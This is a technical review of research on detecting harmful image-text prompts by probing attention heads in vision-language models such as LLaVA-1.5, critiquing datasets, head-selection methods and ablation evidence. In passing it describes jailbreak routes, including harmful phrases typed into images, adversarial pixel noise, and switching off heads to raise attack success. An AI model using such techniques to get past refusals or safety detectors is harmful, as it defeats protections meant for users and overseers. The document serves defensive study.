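# Attention heads that flag harmful image-text prompts before a vision-language model answers

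## What the detectors read and what they are tested on

A vision-language model takes images as well as text and answers in text. Developers train these models, or the language models inside them, to refuse requests for harmful material. Adding pictures makes that training less effective. In *MM-SafetyBench*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) tested LLaVA-1.5, a leading open model at the time. It answered about 5% of malicious questions on illegal activity when they came with an unrelated picture. When the picture spelled out the harmful phrase and the text only referred to it, the 7-billion-parameter version answered 79%.

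One way to stop harmful requests before a model answers is to read its internal activations while it processes the prompt. Attention heads are the parallel units that copy information between positions in the input. In *Spot Risks Before Speaking! Unraveling Safety Attention Heads in Large Vision-Language Models*, Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that a small share of a model's heads produce different outputs for harmful and benign prompts. They called these safety heads and trained a simple classifier, SAHs, on their outputs.

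### From the prompt to the first word

A vision-language model first passes an image through a vision encoder, a network that turns pictures into a series of vectors. A projector then converts these vectors into the format that the language model uses for its own tokens, the word fragments into which it splits text. The language model processes the resulting image tokens and the text tokens as one sequence, through the same layers. *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (Zong, Bohdal and colleagues, 2024) describes an encoder, a projection layer and a pretrained language model as the typical parts of such systems. In LLaVA-1.5, the encoder comes from CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, and the language model is Vicuna.

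The 7-billion-parameter version has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each, 1,024 heads in all. At every token position a layer receives a vector of 4,096 numbers, the hidden state, and adds to it. Zheng and colleagues write the step from one layer to the next as

$$x_{l+1} = x_l + \sum_{h=1}^{H} O_l^h a_l^h, \qquad a_l^h = \mathrm{Att}_l^h(x_l)$$

Here $x_l$ is the hidden state that enters layer $l$, $H$ is the number of heads, and $a_l^h$ is the vector that head $h$ outputs, which has 128 numbers in this model. The matrix $O_l^h$ maps those numbers back to the full width so that the layer can add them to the running sum. This simplified formula omits the normalisation steps and the feed-forward block, which follows the heads in each layer and adds its own term. A head detector reads $a_l^h$ before it merges with the other contributions. *HiddenDetect* (Jiang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) instead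 monitors the hidden states, where all earlier contributions are already mixed.

After the last layer, the model turns the hidden state at the final prompt position into a score, or logit, for each of the 32,000 tokens in LLaVA's vocabulary, and uses these scores to produce the first word of its answer. The computation from prompt to scores is the first forward pass. Zheng and colleagues take the head activations from this pass at the last prompt position, where the heads can use information from the whole prompt. When they instead averaged activations over all prompt tokens, accuracy on one test set fell from 95% to 67%.

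### Attention weights and head outputs

A head's output is easy to confuse with its attention weights, which are what heat maps of attention show. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, separate the two in the standard formula, which in slightly simplified notation reads

$$h_i = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{Q_i K_i^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right) V_i$$

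The softmax term gives the weights. The head compares a query vector from the current position with a key vector from every position up to it, scales the results by a constant, and uses the softmax function to turn them into weights that add up to one. The output is the average of the value vectors, $V_i$, under those weights. The weights determine only where the head copies from. Two heads can each put 90% of their weight on the same image patch and still output unrelated vectors, because they compute different values from it.

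Some safety work uses attention weights. *Attention Misses Visual Risk* (2025) takes the largest weight that any text token gives each image token and averages this over the three heads with the strongest attention. The resulting map of which parts of a picture the text draws on is useful for checking whether a dangerous object gets any attention, but it doesn't show what a head extracted from the object. Zheng and colleagues read that extracted content.

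### Linear probes

A linear probe is a classifier with one adjustable weight for each number in the activation. For a single head, Zheng and colleagues write it as

$$g_\theta(a_l^h) = \mathrm{sigmoid}(\langle \theta, a_l^h \rangle)$$

The angle brackets denote the inner product, which is the sum of each entry of the activation multiplied by the matching entry of $\theta$. The sigmoid function maps this sum to a value between 0 and 1. For example, 2 becomes 0.88 and −2 becomes 0.12. Values above 0.5 count as harmful. Logistic regression finds $\theta$ from labelled prompts by minimising $-[y \log \hat{y} + (1-y)\log(1-\hat{y})]$, where $y$ is 1 for a harmful prompt and 0 for a benign one, and $\hat{y}$ is the probe's output. *The Safety Reminder* (2025) applies the same kind of classifier to final-layer hidden states and adds a constant to the sum, so the boundary does not have to pass through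 the origin.

A probe that scores well shows that a flat boundary in activation space separates harmful prompts from benign ones. But the model may not use that difference when it refuses, and the difference may be something that accompanies harmfulness in the test data rather than harmfulness itself.

Reading the heads adds little computation because the model computes their outputs anyway. A classifier on 32 heads only has to multiply 4,096 numbers by 4,096 weights, whereas a full reply in the same experiments could run to 512 tokens, each with its own forward pass. Zheng and colleagues measured their detector at 61 times the speed of the one in *Eyes Closed, Safety On* (2024), which needs the model to generate text first. The first forward pass may also be the best one to read. In *The First to Know*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained probes on the logits of seven vision-language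 models, and the probes' performance fell gradually from the first token of the answer to the third.

### How harm reaches the model

An attacker can put the harmful content in the text of the question, next to an innocent picture, or in the picture itself, as an image or as written words. Liu and colleagues compared these routes on LLaVA-1.5-7B across 13 kinds of question. The model answered 41% of the questions as plain text, 45% when a generated picture illustrated the key phrase, 72% when the picture showed the phrase in black letters on white, and 72% when the picture combined the illustration and the lettering. They suspect that a relevant picture activates the part of the model that links vision to language, which developers usually train without safety examples.

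In a pixel-noise attack, the attacker starts with an ordinary photograph and uses the model's own gradients to compute pixel changes that make a harmful answer more likely, with a limit on how much each pixel may change. Most research on attacks in this field involves images or video, including 58 of the 65 studies tabulated in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026).

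*Can't See the Forest for the Trees* (2025) collects image-text pairs in which the image and the text are each harmless alone but unsafe together. None of the datasets Zheng and colleagues used to test their detector isolates this case.

### The test sets

Zheng and colleagues used five sets.

| Set | Harmful prompts | Benign prompts | Where the harm sits |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM-SafetyBench | 1,680 questions with three images each (5,040 pairs) | none | picture, or words in the picture |
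| VLGuard, test part | 558 safe images with an unsafe instruction; 442 unsafe images | the same 558 safe images with a safe instruction | instruction or picture |
| VLSafe, "examine" part | 1,110 | none | text |
| ADV-64 | 100 altered images | the 100 originals | pixel noise |
| ImgJP | 60 altered images | the 60 originals | pixel noise |

For MM-SafetyBench, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 write questions that usage policies forbid a model to answer, then extracted the phrase that makes each question harmful. They rendered the phrase as a generated picture, as text, and as the two stacked together, and reworded the question to refer to the image instead of including the phrase. For example, a question about running an illegal online gambling operation becomes a request for the steps of the activity named at the bottom of the image. Both *SGM* (2025) and *Scenes as an Attack Surface* (2026)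 build on the dataset.

However, only eight of its 13 "harmful" scenarios, such as fraud, malware and hate speech, clearly fit that label. The other five are political lobbying, government decisions, and legal, financial and health advice, and they supply 708 of the 1,680 questions (42%). Liu and colleagues note that the key phrases in the three advice scenarios are typically harmless, and that a safe reply there is one with a disclaimer. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered between 79% and 95% of the questions in these five scenarios even when they were posed as plain text. *Eyes Closed, Safety On* drops the five because text-only models also do badly on them, and *Scenes as an Attack Surface* also keeps eight categories. Zheng and colleagues kept all 13, so their detector also learns to flag requests for investment advice.

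MM-SafetyBench also has no benign prompts, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Zhao and colleagues first tried adding ordinary questions from other benchmarks, which made the task far too easy. They then used the same pipeline that produced the harmful pairs to generate 1,800 safe ones, 200 on each of nine topics including law, finance and health. Zheng and colleagues drew 1,680 of these to match the harmful questions, used only the combined type of picture, and set aside 1,448 harmful questions for testing.

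Even in this matched set, a classifier can predict most labels from the question alone. Zhao and colleagues trained one on CLIP's embedding of the question, without the picture or a language model, and it separated harmful from safe prompts with 89.8% accuracy, compared with 90.1% for a probe on LLaVA's own logits. They also found that harmful questions often contain phrases such as "without leaving a trace" and that the harmful pictures are darker and gloomier than the safe ones. Zheng and colleagues write that the two classes differ only in their images, which is hard to reconcile with the accuracy of the text-only classifier. A high score on MM-SafetyBench can therefore come partly from vocabulary.

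VLGuard is better designed for this purpose. Zong and colleagues paired every safe picture with both a safe and an unsafe instruction, so on that part of the set a detector cannot tell safe prompts from unsafe ones by the picture alone. Zheng and colleagues seem to have used only this part. Their attack success rate for unprotected LLaVA-1.5 on VLGuard, 83.87%, equals 468 out of 558, and a classifier they trained on the vision encoder's activations scored exactly 50%, as it would if each picture appeared once under each label. If they did use only this part, their VLGuard figures measure how well a detector finds harmful instructions but provide little evidence of how well it finds harmful pictures. VLSafe also tests harmful text, and because it has no benign prompts, it can only measure how many attacks a detector catches.

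Zheng and colleagues made the adversarial images themselves, using published recipes and LLaVA-1.5-7B as the target. For ADV-64 they ran 3,000 optimisation steps on 100 ordinary photographs to make the model more likely to output any of 66 derogatory sentences. They call the noise unnoticeable, but its limit of 64 on a 0 to 255 scale lets each pixel change by up to a quarter of its range. Their printed examples from both sets pair the altered image with an openly harmful request, so a detector could succeed on them by responding to the words.

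### Attack success, pass rate and AUROC

Attack success rate is the share of harmful prompts that the model does not refuse. Some of the experiments by Zheng and colleagues instead use the reject rate, the share that it does refuse. Pass rate is the share of benign prompts that the model answers, and it has had less attention than attack success rate. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *VSCBench* that most safety methods for these models have neglected the refusal of safe questions.

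Suppose a detector scores two harmful prompts 0.9 and 0.4 and two benign prompts 0.6 and 0.1, and the model answers every prompt the detector lets through. With the threshold at 0.5, the detector blocks one harmful and one benign prompt, so attack success and pass rate are both 50%. Raising the threshold to 0.7 increases the pass rate to 100% and leaves attack success at 50%. Lowering it to 0.3 reduces attack success to zero, with a pass rate of 50%. AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold, is the probability that a random harmful prompt scores above a random benign one. The harmful prompt scores higher in three of the four possible pairs here, so the AUROC is 0.75. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect detector reaches 1.0.

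Studies also differ in what they count as a refusal. Zheng and colleagues search each reply for any of 35 phrases, including "I'm sorry" and "It's important to note". A helpful answer to a harmful question can easily contain the second phrase and be counted as a refusal, while a rambling reply that ignores the question and contains none of the phrases counts as a successful attack. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 judge whether the reply engages with the request, and they count irrelevant replies as failed attacks. For LLaVA-1.5-7B with the combined pictures, Liu and colleagues report an attack success rate of 72%, and Zheng and colleagues report 87%. Rates from different studies are therefore a poor basis for ranking detectors.

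### Where the idea came from

The search for safety heads began in text-only models. In October 2024, Zhou and colleagues disabled heads one at a time and measured how much the model's response to a harmful question changed. In Llama-2-7b-chat, disabling a single head raised the attack success rate from 0.04 to 0.64. In December, *Enhancing Few-Shot Vision-Language Classification with Large Multimodal Model Features* (2024) used internal features of vision-language models as few-shot classifiers, and turned VLGuard into a task of classifying inputs as harmful or unharmful.

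Zheng and colleagues followed in January 2025 with LLaVA-1.5-7B, MiniGPT-4 and Qwen-VL-Chat, all models from 2023. They defined a safety head as one whose output separates harmful from benign prompts even when the probe is trained on only a couple of examples, whereas Zhou and colleagues had used the term for a head whose removal changes how the model responds to a harmful request. Zheng and colleagues tested the effect of removing their heads separately, after identifying them.

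## Probing studies that locate the heads

Zheng and colleagues find safety heads by training a separate probe on the output of each head and comparing how well the probes do. When the probes train on 10% of the data, more than half of the heads look like good detectors, but when they train on about two prompts, only the small group of safety heads still does.

### One probe for every head

Zheng and colleagues store every head's output at the last token of each prompt. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, they then fit 1,024 logistic regressions, one on each head's outputs, and score each regression by its accuracy on held-out validation prompts.

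Reading the heads before the end of the prompt would miss part of it. The image usually comes first, so the activations at the image tokens contain nothing about the question. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) confirms this in Qwen3-VL-8B, a newer model than those Zheng and colleagues used. Attention from image tokens to text tokens was exactly zero, and replacing the question with another of the same length left the activations at the image positions bit-for-bit identical. Accuracy on MM-SafetyBench also fell, from 95.4% to 89.6%, when Zheng and colleagues read the heads at the last step of generating the answer instead of at the end of the prompt.

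In their first experiment, Zheng and colleagues used harmful prompts from MM-SafetyBench and the matched benign prompts from Zhao and colleagues. To avoid overfitting, they trained the probes on 10% of the data and validated on 90%, the reverse of the usual proportions. Probes on more than half of the heads were over 80% accurate, and these heads were in many different layers. Zheng and colleagues conclude that most heads separate malicious from benign prompts linearly.

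That finding is of little help in choosing heads, because more than 500 of them pass the test. The 80% threshold is also low for this dataset, since Zhao and colleagues reached 89.8% from the wording of the question alone. A head can therefore pass simply because its output reflects some of the vocabulary.

### Why two examples

Zheng and colleagues then cut the training data in steps from 10% to 0.1%, or two samples by their count. The number of heads above 80% accuracy dropped quickly, but a small subset stayed above it. They repeated the 0.1% experiment 20 times, and these heads had high average accuracy and low variance across runs.

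They explain the choice in one sentence, which states that training on fewer samples makes a model focus on key attributes, and they cite work on text classification and feature selection. The mechanics are easy to work out. A probe on one LLaVA head has 128 weights. Given a few hundred examples, logistic regression can find a faint difference between harmful and benign prompts even when the head's output varies much more for other reasons. Two examples don't contain enough information for that. If $a_+$ is the head's output for the harmful prompt and $a_-$ its output for the benign one, and the two vectors have the same length, gradient descent from zero gives weights that point along their difference:

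$$\theta \propto a_+ - a_-$$

The probe therefore checks which of the two training prompts a new prompt resembles more.

Suppose a head outputs only two numbers. The first depends on whether the prompt is harmful, and the second on whether the picture is bright or dark, which is unrelated to harm here. In a harm-dominated head, the first number is 5 or −5 and the second is 1 or −1. In a brightness-dominated head, the first is 1 or −1 and the second is 5 or −5. With hundreds of examples, a probe for harm reaches 100% accuracy on either head.

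Suppose a probe is trained on one pair, a harmful prompt with a bright picture and a benign prompt with a dark one. The harm-dominated head outputs (5, 1) and (−5, −1), so the probe's weights are proportional to (10, 2). Harmfulness then moves a new prompt's score up or down by 50 and brightness moves it by 2, so the probe labels every prompt correctly. For the brightness-dominated head, the weights are proportional to (2, 10). Brightness now moves the score by 50 and harmfulness by 2, so the probe sorts prompts by brightness and gets 50% accuracy. This probe works only when the two training pictures are equally bright. If that happens half the time, its accuracy averages 75% over many random pairs, with each run at either 50% or 100%, while the harm-dominated head scores 100% every time. A single run may therefore not separate the two heads, but the average and variance over 20 runs do.

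Training on a few examples favours heads whose output varies more between harmful and benign prompts than in any other way. It cannot show whether those heads respond to harmfulness itself or to something correlated with it in the dataset. A head that responded mainly to phrases typical of harmful questions in MM-SafetyBench, or to gloomy pictures, would pass the same test. Zheng and colleagues didn't run the search on data in which harm and wording vary independently.

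A single pair also yields only one direction in activation space, and detecting harmful pictures may take many. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) looked for neurons (individual units in the feed-forward blocks) that respond to unsafe content. It combined about 4,800 images with the same neutral question to isolate the effect of the pictures. Five linear directions were enough to capture safety information from text, but capturing it from images took at least 50. If heads behave like neurons here, a search with one or two examples will tend to pick heads that respond to harmful wording and miss much of what distinguishes harmful pictures.

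### The search that builds the detector

To build their detector, Zheng and colleagues turned the second experiment into an automatic search:

1. Draw one harmful and one benign prompt at random from the training set.
2. Fit a probe to every head on that pair and measure its accuracy on the validation set.
3. Repeat with new random draws, 20 times in all.
4. Take the $k$ heads with the highest accuracy and average their accuracies to get $\mathrm{Acc}_k$.
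5. If $\mathrm{Acc}_k$ exceeds a preset threshold $\epsilon_{th}$, keep those $k$ heads. If it doesn't, increase the number of training examples and start again.

The paper reports that most datasets need only one or two shots before some heads pass 80%. It doesn't give the value of the threshold. The choice of $k$ also affects how well the detector transfers to other datasets.

Their description doesn't specify the order of steps 3 and 4. They may average each head's accuracy over the 20 runs and then pick the best $k$ heads, or pick the best $k$ heads in each run and average afterwards. Only the first order makes full use of the repetition. In the example above, the brightness-dominated head has a perfect score in half of the runs, so it would often enter the top $k$ if heads were selected within each run. Averaging first would keep it out, because its average is 75%.

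For MM-SafetyBench, the search used 232 harmful questions, about 14% of the total, or 464 prompts if each has a benign partner. The test questions did not influence which heads the search chose. For VLGuard, Zheng and colleagues ran a new search on that dataset's training split. They do not report how many heads the two searches share, which would directly test whether a model has one set of safety heads or a different set for each benchmark.

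### Sparse attention vectors

A month earlier, *Enhancing Few-Shot Vision-Language Classification with Large Multimodal Model Features*, by Mitra, Huang and colleagues, described sparse attention vectors, a related method for any classification task. An attention vector here is the output of a head, not its attention weights. The method needs no gradient-based training and uses about 20 labelled examples per class.

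For each head, it first averages the outputs over the examples of each class. In the notation used above for head outputs, the mean for class $c$ is

$$\mu_c^{l,h} = \frac{1}{n_c} \sum_{j:\, y_j = c} a_l^h(x_j)$$

where $n_c$ is the number of examples in the class and $y_j$ is the label of example $x_j$. The method then compares each example with each class mean by cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two vectors and ignores their lengths:

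$$s_{l,h}(x, c) = \frac{a_l^h(x) \cdot \mu_c^{l,h}}{\lVert a_l^h(x) \rVert \, \lVert \mu_c^{l,h} \rVert}$$

The head assigns the example to the class with the highest similarity, $\hat{y}_{l,h}(x) = \arg\max_c s_{l,h}(x, c)$. Its score is the number of examples that it assigns correctly:

$$\mathrm{score}(l,h) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_{l,h}(x_i) = y_i]$$

The 20 heads with the highest scores form the set $\mathcal{H}$. Each of them assigns a new prompt $q$ to a class, and the class with the most votes wins:

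$$\hat{y}(q) = \arg\max_{c} \sum_{(l,h) \in \mathcal{H}} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_{l,h}(q) = c]$$

Take three heads that output two numbers each, with two harmful and two benign examples:

| Head | Outputs for harmful examples | Outputs for benign examples | Harmful mean | Benign mean | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 0), (4, 2) | (0, 4), (2, 4) | (4, 1) | (1, 4) | 4 of 4 |
| B | (4, 0), (0, 2) | (0, 4), (1, 3) | (2, 1) | (0.5, 3.5) | 3 of 4 |
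| C | (4, 0), (0, 4) | (4, 0), (2, 2) | (2, 2) | (3, 1) | 2 of 4 |

Head B mislabels the harmful example with output (0, 2) as benign, because its cosine similarity is 0.45 with the harmful mean and 0.99 with the benign mean. With $k = 2$, the method keeps heads A and B and drops C. Suppose the three heads output (3, 1), (2, 0) and (3, 0) for a new prompt. Head A has similarities of 1.00 with its harmful mean and 0.54 with its benign mean, and head B has 0.89 and 0.14. Both vote for harmful, so the method labels the prompt harmful. Head C would have voted for benign, with similarities of 0.71 with its harmful mean and 0.95 with its benign mean. If A and B had disagreed, the vote would have tied. Twenty heads can also tie on a question with two classes, and the formula has no rule for breaking the tie.

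Mitra and colleagues ran the method on LLaVA-OneVision-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B, which are newer than the models Zheng and colleagues studied. For VLGuard, they labelled a prompt harmful if either the image or the instruction was unsafe. They also added a yes-or-no question to every prompt, asking whether the image and instruction are harmful, so the heads they select are active while the model prepares to answer that question. Zheng and colleagues record heads while the model prepares to respond to the request itself, so the two methods may find different heads even in the same model.

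The choice of token also mattered here. On a test of whether a claim about an image is false, the method reached 80.8% with the last token, 49.8% with a middle token and 49.4% with the first. IBM used the same selection procedure for harmful prompts in *Granite Vision* (2025), the report on a small model for reading documents.

Giving every selected head one vote can waste information. *CALM* (2026), which extends the method to models that take audio, points out that equal votes assume all heads are equally reliable for every class, and it weights them separately for each class. In a safety detector, a head might recognise harmful prompts well but often mislabel benign ones. However, when Mitra and colleagues adjusted the weights of the 20 heads as new labelled examples came in, accuracy on the false-claim test fell from 82.0% to 73.2%. They suggest that the selection may already have picked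 good heads, leaving little to gain from ranking them further.

### Selection by chance

Both methods test hundreds of heads and keep the best, so some heads could score well by luck. The size of this effect depends on the number of examples used to score each head.

Suppose that none of the 1,024 heads carries any information, and that each probe labels $n$ prompts at random, half of them harmful. The accuracy of one probe then varies around 50% with a standard deviation of $0.5/\sqrt{n}$. The highest of 1,024 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average about 3.25 standard deviations above the mean. The best head would therefore score roughly

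$$0.5 + 3.25 \times \frac{0.5}{\sqrt{n}}$$

With 40 examples, as in a two-class task for sparse attention vectors, the best head would reach about 75% by chance, and the 20 best would average about 69%. With 464 prompts, the size of Zheng and colleagues' search set, the best head would reach about 57%, and the 32 best would average 55%. If they validated on only nine tenths of those prompts, the best head would score 58%.

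Luck is a poor explanation for the heads that Zheng and colleagues found, because an accuracy of 80% on 464 prompts is about 13 standard deviations above chance. The heads are also not independent, since all heads in a layer receive the same hidden state. Correlated heads amount to fewer separate attempts, so the best score expected from luck alone would be lower than a calculation that assumes independence suggests.

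Sparse attention vectors are more exposed to this problem because the method uses few examples and scores each head on the same examples that define its class means, so every example pulls the mean of its own class towards itself. In the table above, head C gets the harmful example (0, 4) right only because that example makes up half of the harmful mean. With each example left out of its own mean, head A still gets four right, head B gets two, and head C gets none, with one tie.

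Scoring examples against means that include them can greatly inflate a head's score. If a head's output were pure noise, spread evenly over 128 dimensions, this method would still label about 96% of 40 examples correctly. Real activations vary mostly along fewer directions, and with noise in only 10 dimensions the figure would be roughly 70%. A head's score is therefore a weak guide to its accuracy on new prompts. Scoring each example against means computed without it would remove the bias with little extra computation.

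Mitra and colleagues measure final accuracy on separate test data, so an inflated score for a head can lead them to pick poor heads but cannot inflate their results. In one experiment, they replaced some of the 20 examples per class with wrong ones. Accuracy on the false-claim test stayed at about 82% with two or five wrong examples, but fell to 50.3% with ten, which is chance for two classes. The method still selected 20 top-scoring heads in that case, and only testing on the separate data showed that they were useless. In another experiment, accuracy across five different sets of examples varied with a standard deviation of 1.7 points around 83.2%.

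In practice, few heads are pure noise, and the more realistic problem is choosing among many fairly good ones. If a head's true accuracy is 85%, its measured accuracy will vary by about 5.6 points between sets of 40 examples and by about 1.7 points between sets of 464. When dozens of heads have similar accuracy, which ones make the top 20 therefore depends partly on which examples the researchers drew. The detector may work equally well with another set of heads, but a claim that these particular heads are special needs evidence that the same ones are selected again with different examples.

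Work on other kinds of heads shows that which heads are selected can depend on undocumented choices. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (2026) tried to reconstruct a stored selection of ten heads associated with social bias in a Qwen model. Following the described procedure recovered three of the ten. Correcting one undocumented choice, the reference layer, raised this to seven.

*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) had more success with a text-only model of 144 heads. It ranked the heads by how much switching each one off hurt a copying task, and the rankings on one half of the data and on held-out data had a rank correlation of 0.974. On the held-out data, the top five heads had a mean effect of 0.412 nats (a unit of log-probability), compared with 0.029 for random heads, and none of 1,000 random draws matched the top five. The same checks would also suit heads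 ranked by probe accuracy instead of the effect of removing them. Zheng and colleagues' closest equivalent is their 20 repetitions, which test whether a head's accuracy depends on the training pair.

### What high probe accuracy shows

High probe accuracy shows that a head's output contains information about harm, but the model may not use that information to refuse. Zheng and colleagues also trained classifiers on activations in the vision encoder, which nobody trained to refuse requests. On MM-SafetyBench these classifiers reached between 92.6% and 94.0%, almost as high as the 95.4% from safety heads in the language model. The same encoder classifiers failed on VLGuard, which Zheng and colleagues take as a reason to prefer the language model. That is a good reason when building a detector, but the MM-SafetyBench result also shows that a component can reach over 90% without any role in safety.

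*Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* examines what such a probe picks up in Qwen3-VL-8B, using the hidden state at the last prompt token rather than single heads. A fixed probe trained on real image-request pairs changed between 6.3% and 32.2% of its predictions when the requests were swapped or replaced with neutral text, so the hidden state does depend on the wording. But when the test contained pairs with the same image, a probe given only the text did as well as one given both text and image. High accuracy on such a test therefore doesn't show whether the model combines the image and the request.

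The study also built groups of four prompts that cross scenes with actions, so that neither the picture nor the text alone predicts the label. A probe limited to one of them can score at most 50%, and the joint probe scored far above that. The last prompt token of this model therefore contains information about whether a picture and a request are dangerous together. Zheng and colleagues have no comparable test for single heads, and running one on their heads would be one of the more useful experiments.

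### Other ways to choose heads

Some newer methods score a head by its contribution to refusal. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025), a study of text-only reasoning models, trained one probe to predict refusal and applied it to each head's contribution in isolation. A score near 1 means that the head promotes refusal, and a score near 0 means that it suppresses refusal. A small fraction of heads had a strong negative effect on refusal, and the study named them refusal suppression heads. Zheng and colleagues' search could easily select such a head, because its output may differ sharply between harmful and benign prompts. The search treats it the same way as a head that promotes refusal.

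*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) measures how far each head's output points along the directions associated with two kinds of refusal, one for questions the model can't answer and one for harmful requests. In its text-only models, most heads scored close to zero on both. By contrast, over half of the heads pass when probes are trained on 10% of the data. The two results are compatible because many heads can carry information about harm while few write along the direction that leads to refusal.

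Other researchers rank heads by the effect of removing each one, a method Zhou and colleagues used in text-only models. *Self-Aware Safety Augmentation* (2025) applies it to LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-v2 and discards any head that also ranks high on ordinary questions about images.

A simpler criterion is how much a head attends to the image, which *Attention Misses Visual Risk* uses to choose its three heads. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) suggests caution, because it found that Qwen3-VL-8B did not depend on the heads that attended most to the image, at least for the task tested. It blocked the image from the 100 heads with the most attention on image tokens and measured how much this reduced the model's probability of a correct answer. On the paper's scale, these heads scored −0.002, compared with an average of −0.001 for random heads from the same layers and 0.125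 for heads from a dedicated discovery procedure.

*Head Pursuit* (2025) also compares its selected heads with random heads from the same layers, in LLaVA-NeXT, Gemma3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Intervening on eight selected heads left LLaVA-NeXT-13B with 78% of its original accuracy at classifying satellite images, compared with 99% for eight random heads. On handwritten digits, intervening on eight selected heads left 97% of the accuracy, but intervening on 16 left 26%. The comparison with random heads is important because some layers matter more than others, so any heads from them may look special.

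These last two studies cover vision-language models from 2024 and later, but they look for heads involved in vision generally, not in safety. The studies that select heads for harmful prompts in newer vision-language models use sparse attention vectors, and none repeats the few-example search. It is an open question whether that search would find a similarly small group of heads in a model such as Qwen3-VL.

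Different criteria can select different heads in the same model, and probe accuracy alone can't show which selection is right. *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* (2026) addresses this problem for heads that locate objects in a picture. It expresses existing scoring methods as variants of a single formula, masks the heads each variant selects, and compares the variants by how much the masking reduces the model's ability to locate objects.

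## Ablation experiments on whether the heads cause refusal

Researchers test whether a head contributes to refusal by switching it off, which is called ablation, and checking whether the model then answers more harmful requests. Zheng and colleagues did this with their safety heads and concluded that the heads protect the model, but their evidence is thin and parts of their account contradict each other. Studies of text-only models give firmer results, and one found that jailbreaks disable some heads while different heads keep signalling harm.

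### Switching off 32 heads

Zheng and colleagues switched off 32 heads at a time by multiplying part of their weights by a very small number. They chose the heads at random, by the accuracy of probes trained on 10% of the data, or by the accuracy of probes trained on 0.1%, the few-example search that defines safety heads. They measured the reject rate on malicious prompts and the score on MM-Vet, a test of general ability in which GPT-4 grades open-ended answers about images.

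Removing random heads made the model lose much of its MM-Vet score and give irrelevant answers. Removing the heads chosen with 10% of the data lowered the reject rate and did less damage to the model. Removing the heads chosen with 0.1% lowered the reject rate by 15% and left MM-Vet almost unchanged. Zheng and colleagues conclude that safety heads act as "shields" against malicious prompts.

The comparison shows that the model can do ordinary tasks without its safety heads. It is less informative about refusal, because removing the random heads broke the model. A better control would be to remove random heads from the same layers as the safety heads, or random sets whose removal preserves the MM-Vet score, and measure how much less often the model refuses.

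The size of the effect is also unclear, because Zheng and colleagues don't specify whether the 15% is a relative drop or a drop in percentage points. In a related experiment, LLaVA-1.5-7B refused 41.92% of malicious prompts. From that rate, a relative drop would leave about 36% and a drop in points would leave about 27%.

Their text also reverses the direction of the effect twice. They write that removing random heads significantly increased the reject rate, then that removing the heads from the 10% probes "also reduces" it. They later write that the reject rate rises steadily as they remove more safety heads, which would mean that the model became safer. The chart's caption lists the removed heads but gives no direction. They probably wrote "reject rate" where they meant attack success rate, since the abstract links ablation to higher attack success.

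### The ImgJP results

Zheng and colleagues repeated the ablation on ImgJP, their set of 60 photographs with adversarial pixel noise, and reported these numbers:

| Safety heads switched off | MM-Vet score | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.8 | 65.1 |
| 16 | 32.0 | 70.8 |
| 32 | 33.7 | 69.9 |
| 64 | 29.3 | 93.4 |

The changes at 16 and 32 heads are too small to interpret. With 60 images, a rate near 65% has a standard error of about 6 percentage points. The rates are not exact multiples of one sixtieth, so Zheng and colleagues may have tried several requests per image, but requests that share an image are not independent. The rise to 93.4% at 64 heads is much larger than this sampling error.

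The table has no results for ablating random heads. Zheng and colleagues' phrase search counts nonsense replies as successful attacks, so ablation could raise the success rate just by breaking the model. The MM-Vet score of 29.3 suggests that the model still worked with 64 heads ablated, but ablating 64 random heads would have shown how much of the jump in attack success was specific to the safety heads.

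The paper also describes the loss of ability at 64 heads in two ways, as a significant drop in MM-Vet in the first experiment and a small one for ImgJP. Both descriptions could refer to the same numbers. MM-Vet doesn't depend on the attack, so removing the same 64 heads should give the same score in both experiments. That score, 29.3, is 4.4 points below the score at 32 heads but only 1.5 below the intact model's 30.8. Another table in the paper gives 31.7 for the intact LLaVA-1.5-7B, so differences of about one point may be noise.

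Ablating the 32 heads with the most accurate probes raised attack success by about 5 points, and ablating the next 32 as well raised it by another 23.5. Probe accuracy may be a poor guide to a head's role in refusal, or several heads may do the same job, so that refusal collapses only when most of them are gone.

### Choosing heads by their effect

Zhou and colleagues avoid this problem by selecting heads according to what happens when they are switched off. Their Safety Head Important Score, or Ships, compares the model's probabilities for its next word before and after the ablation of a head:

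$$\mathrm{Ships}(q, h) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(q;\theta) \,\|\, p(q;\theta \setminus h)\big)$$

Here $q$ is a harmful question, $\theta$ is the intact model and $\theta \setminus h$ is the model without head $h$. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different.

Suppose a model starts its reply with a refusal 90% of the time and with a helpful answer 10% of the time. Without head A, it refuses 88% of the time and helps 12%, which gives A a Ships score of 0.002. Without head B, it refuses 40% of the time and helps 60%, so B scores 0.55. Without head C, it refuses 40% of the time, helps 10% and produces nonsense the other 50%. Head C scores 0.73, the highest of the three, although removing it produced no more helpful answers. Zhou and colleagues argue that refusals to different harmful questions look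 much alike, so a shift away from them suggests compliance. But Ships measures disruption, so they still had to generate replies to confirm that attacks succeeded.

The score for a single question could reflect quirks of that question, so they also define a score for a whole dataset. They collect the final-layer activations for all harmful questions in one matrix and find the main directions in which those activations vary. They repeat this with a head switched off and add up the angles between the two sets of directions. A large total angle means that switching off the head changes how the model represents harmful questions in general.

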